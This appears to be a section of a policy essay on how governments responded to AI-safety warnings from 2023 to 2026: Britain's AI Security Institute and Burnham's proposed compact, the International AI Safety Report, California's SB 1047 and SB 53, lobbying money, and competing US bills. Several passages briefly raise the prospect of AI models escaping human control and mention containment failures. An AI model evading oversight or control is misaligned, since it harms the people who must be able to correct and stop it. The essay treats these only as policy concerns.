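
### What later governments kept

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. It had not passed such a law when Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. Labour kept the institute but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name reflected a greater focus on crime and national security, and ministers said the institute would not work on bias or free speech.

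On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors, including Sunak's former adviser Henry de Zoete, sent Burnham a warning. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they wrote that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the letter as finding "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

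The next day, Burnham read from the letter before a parliamentary committee. The MP Liam Byrne, who questioned him, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Asked what had prompted the speech, Burnham named the institute, conversations with other leaders, and the AI companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed. He also credited Sunak with setting up the institute.

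The letter's message lost some of its uncertainty as it spread. The directors had said it was highly uncertain whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. Burnham added that this prospect seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times then attributed his remark to the letter.

Burnham's proposals appear in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

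1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had added £500 million in total for testing advanced models, defending against cyberattacks, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so we can't tell how much will go to preventing a loss of control. The only bill in the announcement concerns cybersecurity.

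The most visible event of the month was a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry that forced services offline. Burnham thought AI tools had probably made it possible. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Criminals using AI are a different danger from AI that escapes control, but the attack made it easier for Burnham to raise both.

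Other warnings about AI got a slower response. Parliament's human rights committee had reported in September on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to seek redress when AI harms them. The government's response was due by November 14 but had not appeared by November 17. People who think talk of losing control distracts from present harms can fairly cite this delay, although governments often respond late.

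### A scientific report for governments

At Bletchley the governments also asked Bengio to lead a review of the science. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025. The latest edition, from February 2026, involved more than 100 experts. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of its advisory panel.

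Sunak had modelled the idea for the AI report on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments approve that panel's summaries line by line, but the scientists who write the AI report decide what goes into it, and they make no policy recommendations.

The International AI Safety Report includes disagreements among experts as well as points of agreement. The 2025 edition said experts broadly agreed that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control. They disagreed about what might happen later. Some thought a loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The 2026 edition still leaves this disagreement open.

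An official who reads such a passage learns that serious people hold each view, so a lobbyist will find it harder to persuade her that experts all dismiss the danger or all expect it. She doesn't learn which view is right or how many people hold each one. Bengio's own opinions are well known, which gives sceptics a reason to suspect the choice of topics, but the range of authors and nominating countries limits how far his opinions could shape the report. According to TIME, the United States declined to back the 2026 edition.

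### Sacramento and Paris

California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that was much tougher than Britain's proposal. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and be able to shut a model down completely. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage.

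Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported California's SB 1047, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress. The bill passed both houses by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

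Newsom argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. This was a reasonable objection to the bill's design, but he might also have made it if he had given in to his state's biggest companies, and his letter doesn't show whether he had.

Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law based on the defeated 2024 bill that the experts had supported. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it leaves out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and liability for disasters.

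The Paris summit in February 2025 continued the series of meetings that began at Bletchley, but safety was no longer the main focus. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit, and President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of planned investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Amodei called the meeting a missed opportunity.

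The delegates had the first full edition of Bengio's report, which had come out less than two weeks before the summit. But three weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap model that came close to the best American ones. Many governments found the release more urgent than anything in the report, and it made them worry about falling behind.

### Who paid for the advice

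In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of a network of AI advisers in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed them, through its fellowship, with congressional committees and in several government departments. Critics objected that the advisers steered lawmakers toward remote catastrophes and toward licensing rules that would suit the leading AI companies. They had some grounds for suspicion, because Open Philanthropy had given money to OpenAI and one of the foundation's co-founders was married to Anthropic's president.

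That December Politico reported that RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biological threats, and that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, so the requirement lasted about fifteen months.

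Defenders of the network reply that industry spends far more. More than 450 organisations lobbied the US government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. They spent $957 million on lobbying, according to a count based on figures from the research group OpenSecrets, but that total includes lobbying on other issues, such as taxes and defence contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $2.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024, much less than the grants to RAND, while Meta spent $24 million. Which side appears to spend more therefore depends on which companies and which lobbying are counted.

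A small fellowship programme could have more influence than its budget suggests, because a fellow may be on the senator's staff and help write the changes that a lobbyist has to ask for. Nobody seems to have measured how many provisions the fellows shaped.

Election spending has since far exceeded these sums. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. By then it was one of the largest donors in favour of regulation, and the industry was no longer united on the issue.

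The side with more money has not always won. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had wanted the ban.

### Anthropic's bill

On July 23, 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among its first five cosponsors. The bill would set national standards for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In August another Democrat, Suhas Subramanyam, asked to add rules on containing models because of the attack on Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

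Little happened for months. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump still opposed regulation. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the same lack of progress in the Senate.

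On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one.

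Safety advocates were angry because they had expected Anthropic to ask for more. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, made the most detailed case against it:

- Outside evaluators would certify themselves, without the standards or licences in the FRONTIER Act, and might compete to offer the easiest audits.
- The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, users and the public, but the bill did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.
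- State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department could not tighten the rules later.

Hashim once ran communications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so he is closer to the safety advocates than to a neutral reporter. But he also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures of containment and AI that does AI research. He wants a court involved partly because the government had already targeted Anthropic. A government with the power to block dangerous models could also use it to punish a company that the president dislikes. That is a good argument for letting courts review a decision to block a model, but it doesn't justify self-certified evaluators.

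Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

### Voters

The public worried about AI before the issue became politically important. In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, and that August the Pew Research Center found that 52% were more concerned than excited about it. Congress could ignore these polls because few people voted on the issue.

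In the November 2026 midterm elections, the Democrats won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is good evidence that politicians now have a reason to act on AI. It doesn't show much about whether voters worry about extinction, because a voter angry about a data centre's electricity use would have given the same answer as one who fears losing control of AI.

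On November 19, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced a proposal, the SAFE AI Act, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). By December 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) had compared it with two other serious bills on advanced AI.

| Bill | Who checks the models | How the government could stop one | Stronger state laws |
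|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, October | Evaluators who certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Through a new regulator | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | By refusing the approval needed for release | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | By order of the Commerce Secretary | Kept |

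Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act goes furthest toward what worried researchers have asked for. Under it, regulators could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set amount of human oversight, so they could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The bill has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. None of the three bills had passed.

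The White House's new Super Intelligence Force also gave leading developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say the administration already requires approval, in practice, before the most advanced models are released. Three months earlier, the president's opposition had been the main reason to expect no action.

### When did warnings lead to action?

Four conditions recur in the cases where officials acted: eminent scientists gave the warning, something visible had just happened, somebody had a proposal ready, and an official with the power to act wanted to. Some of these conditions were usually present when warnings failed, too.

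| Case | Eminent scientists | Visible event | Ready proposal | Receptive official | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate, 2023 | Bengio, Russell | ChatGPT | Licensing outline | Two senators | No law |
| Britain, 2023 | Hinton, Bengio | ChatGPT | Summit and testing team | Prime minister | Both happened |
| California, 2024 | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | None | Finished bill | Legislature but not governor | Veto, then a weaker law |
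| Paris, 2025 | Bengio and his co-authors | DeepSeek's model, which favoured speed | None | Few | Safety lost its place |
| Britain, 2026 | The institute's directors | Attack on a ministry | Four principles | Prime minister | Money and a committee, no compact yet |
| US Congress, 2026 | Many, on both sides | Attack on Hugging Face | Several bills | Some, and more after the election | No law by December 4 |

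The involvement of eminent scientists can't be enough for success, because they were involved in almost every case, including the failures. Having a receptive official at the top fits the results best. Unlike the two senators, both British prime ministers could act without waiting for a legislature. In California, the governor alone could undo the legislature's work.

But we call Sunak receptive partly because he held the summit and built the institute. To explain those actions by his receptiveness, we would need evidence of his attitude from before the summer of 2023, and the policy paper of that March suggests he would not have seemed especially receptive then.

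How much a government is asked to do may matter as much as any of the four conditions. AI companies helped with Sunak's summit and institute, which placed very little burden on them, but fought SB 1047, which would have exposed them to lawsuits. Britain in 2023 might simply be an example of governments doing what is easy. The European code of practice is a partial exception, since it is attached to a law with fines.

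Six cases can't distinguish between these explanations. Four conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations have no example. The cases are also famous, were chosen by people who already knew the outcomes, and influenced one another, since Burnham's institute exists only because of Sunak's. About 30 countries nominated experts for the same scientific report and then attended the same summit in Paris. Comparing what each of those governments did next would be a better test than adding another famous case.
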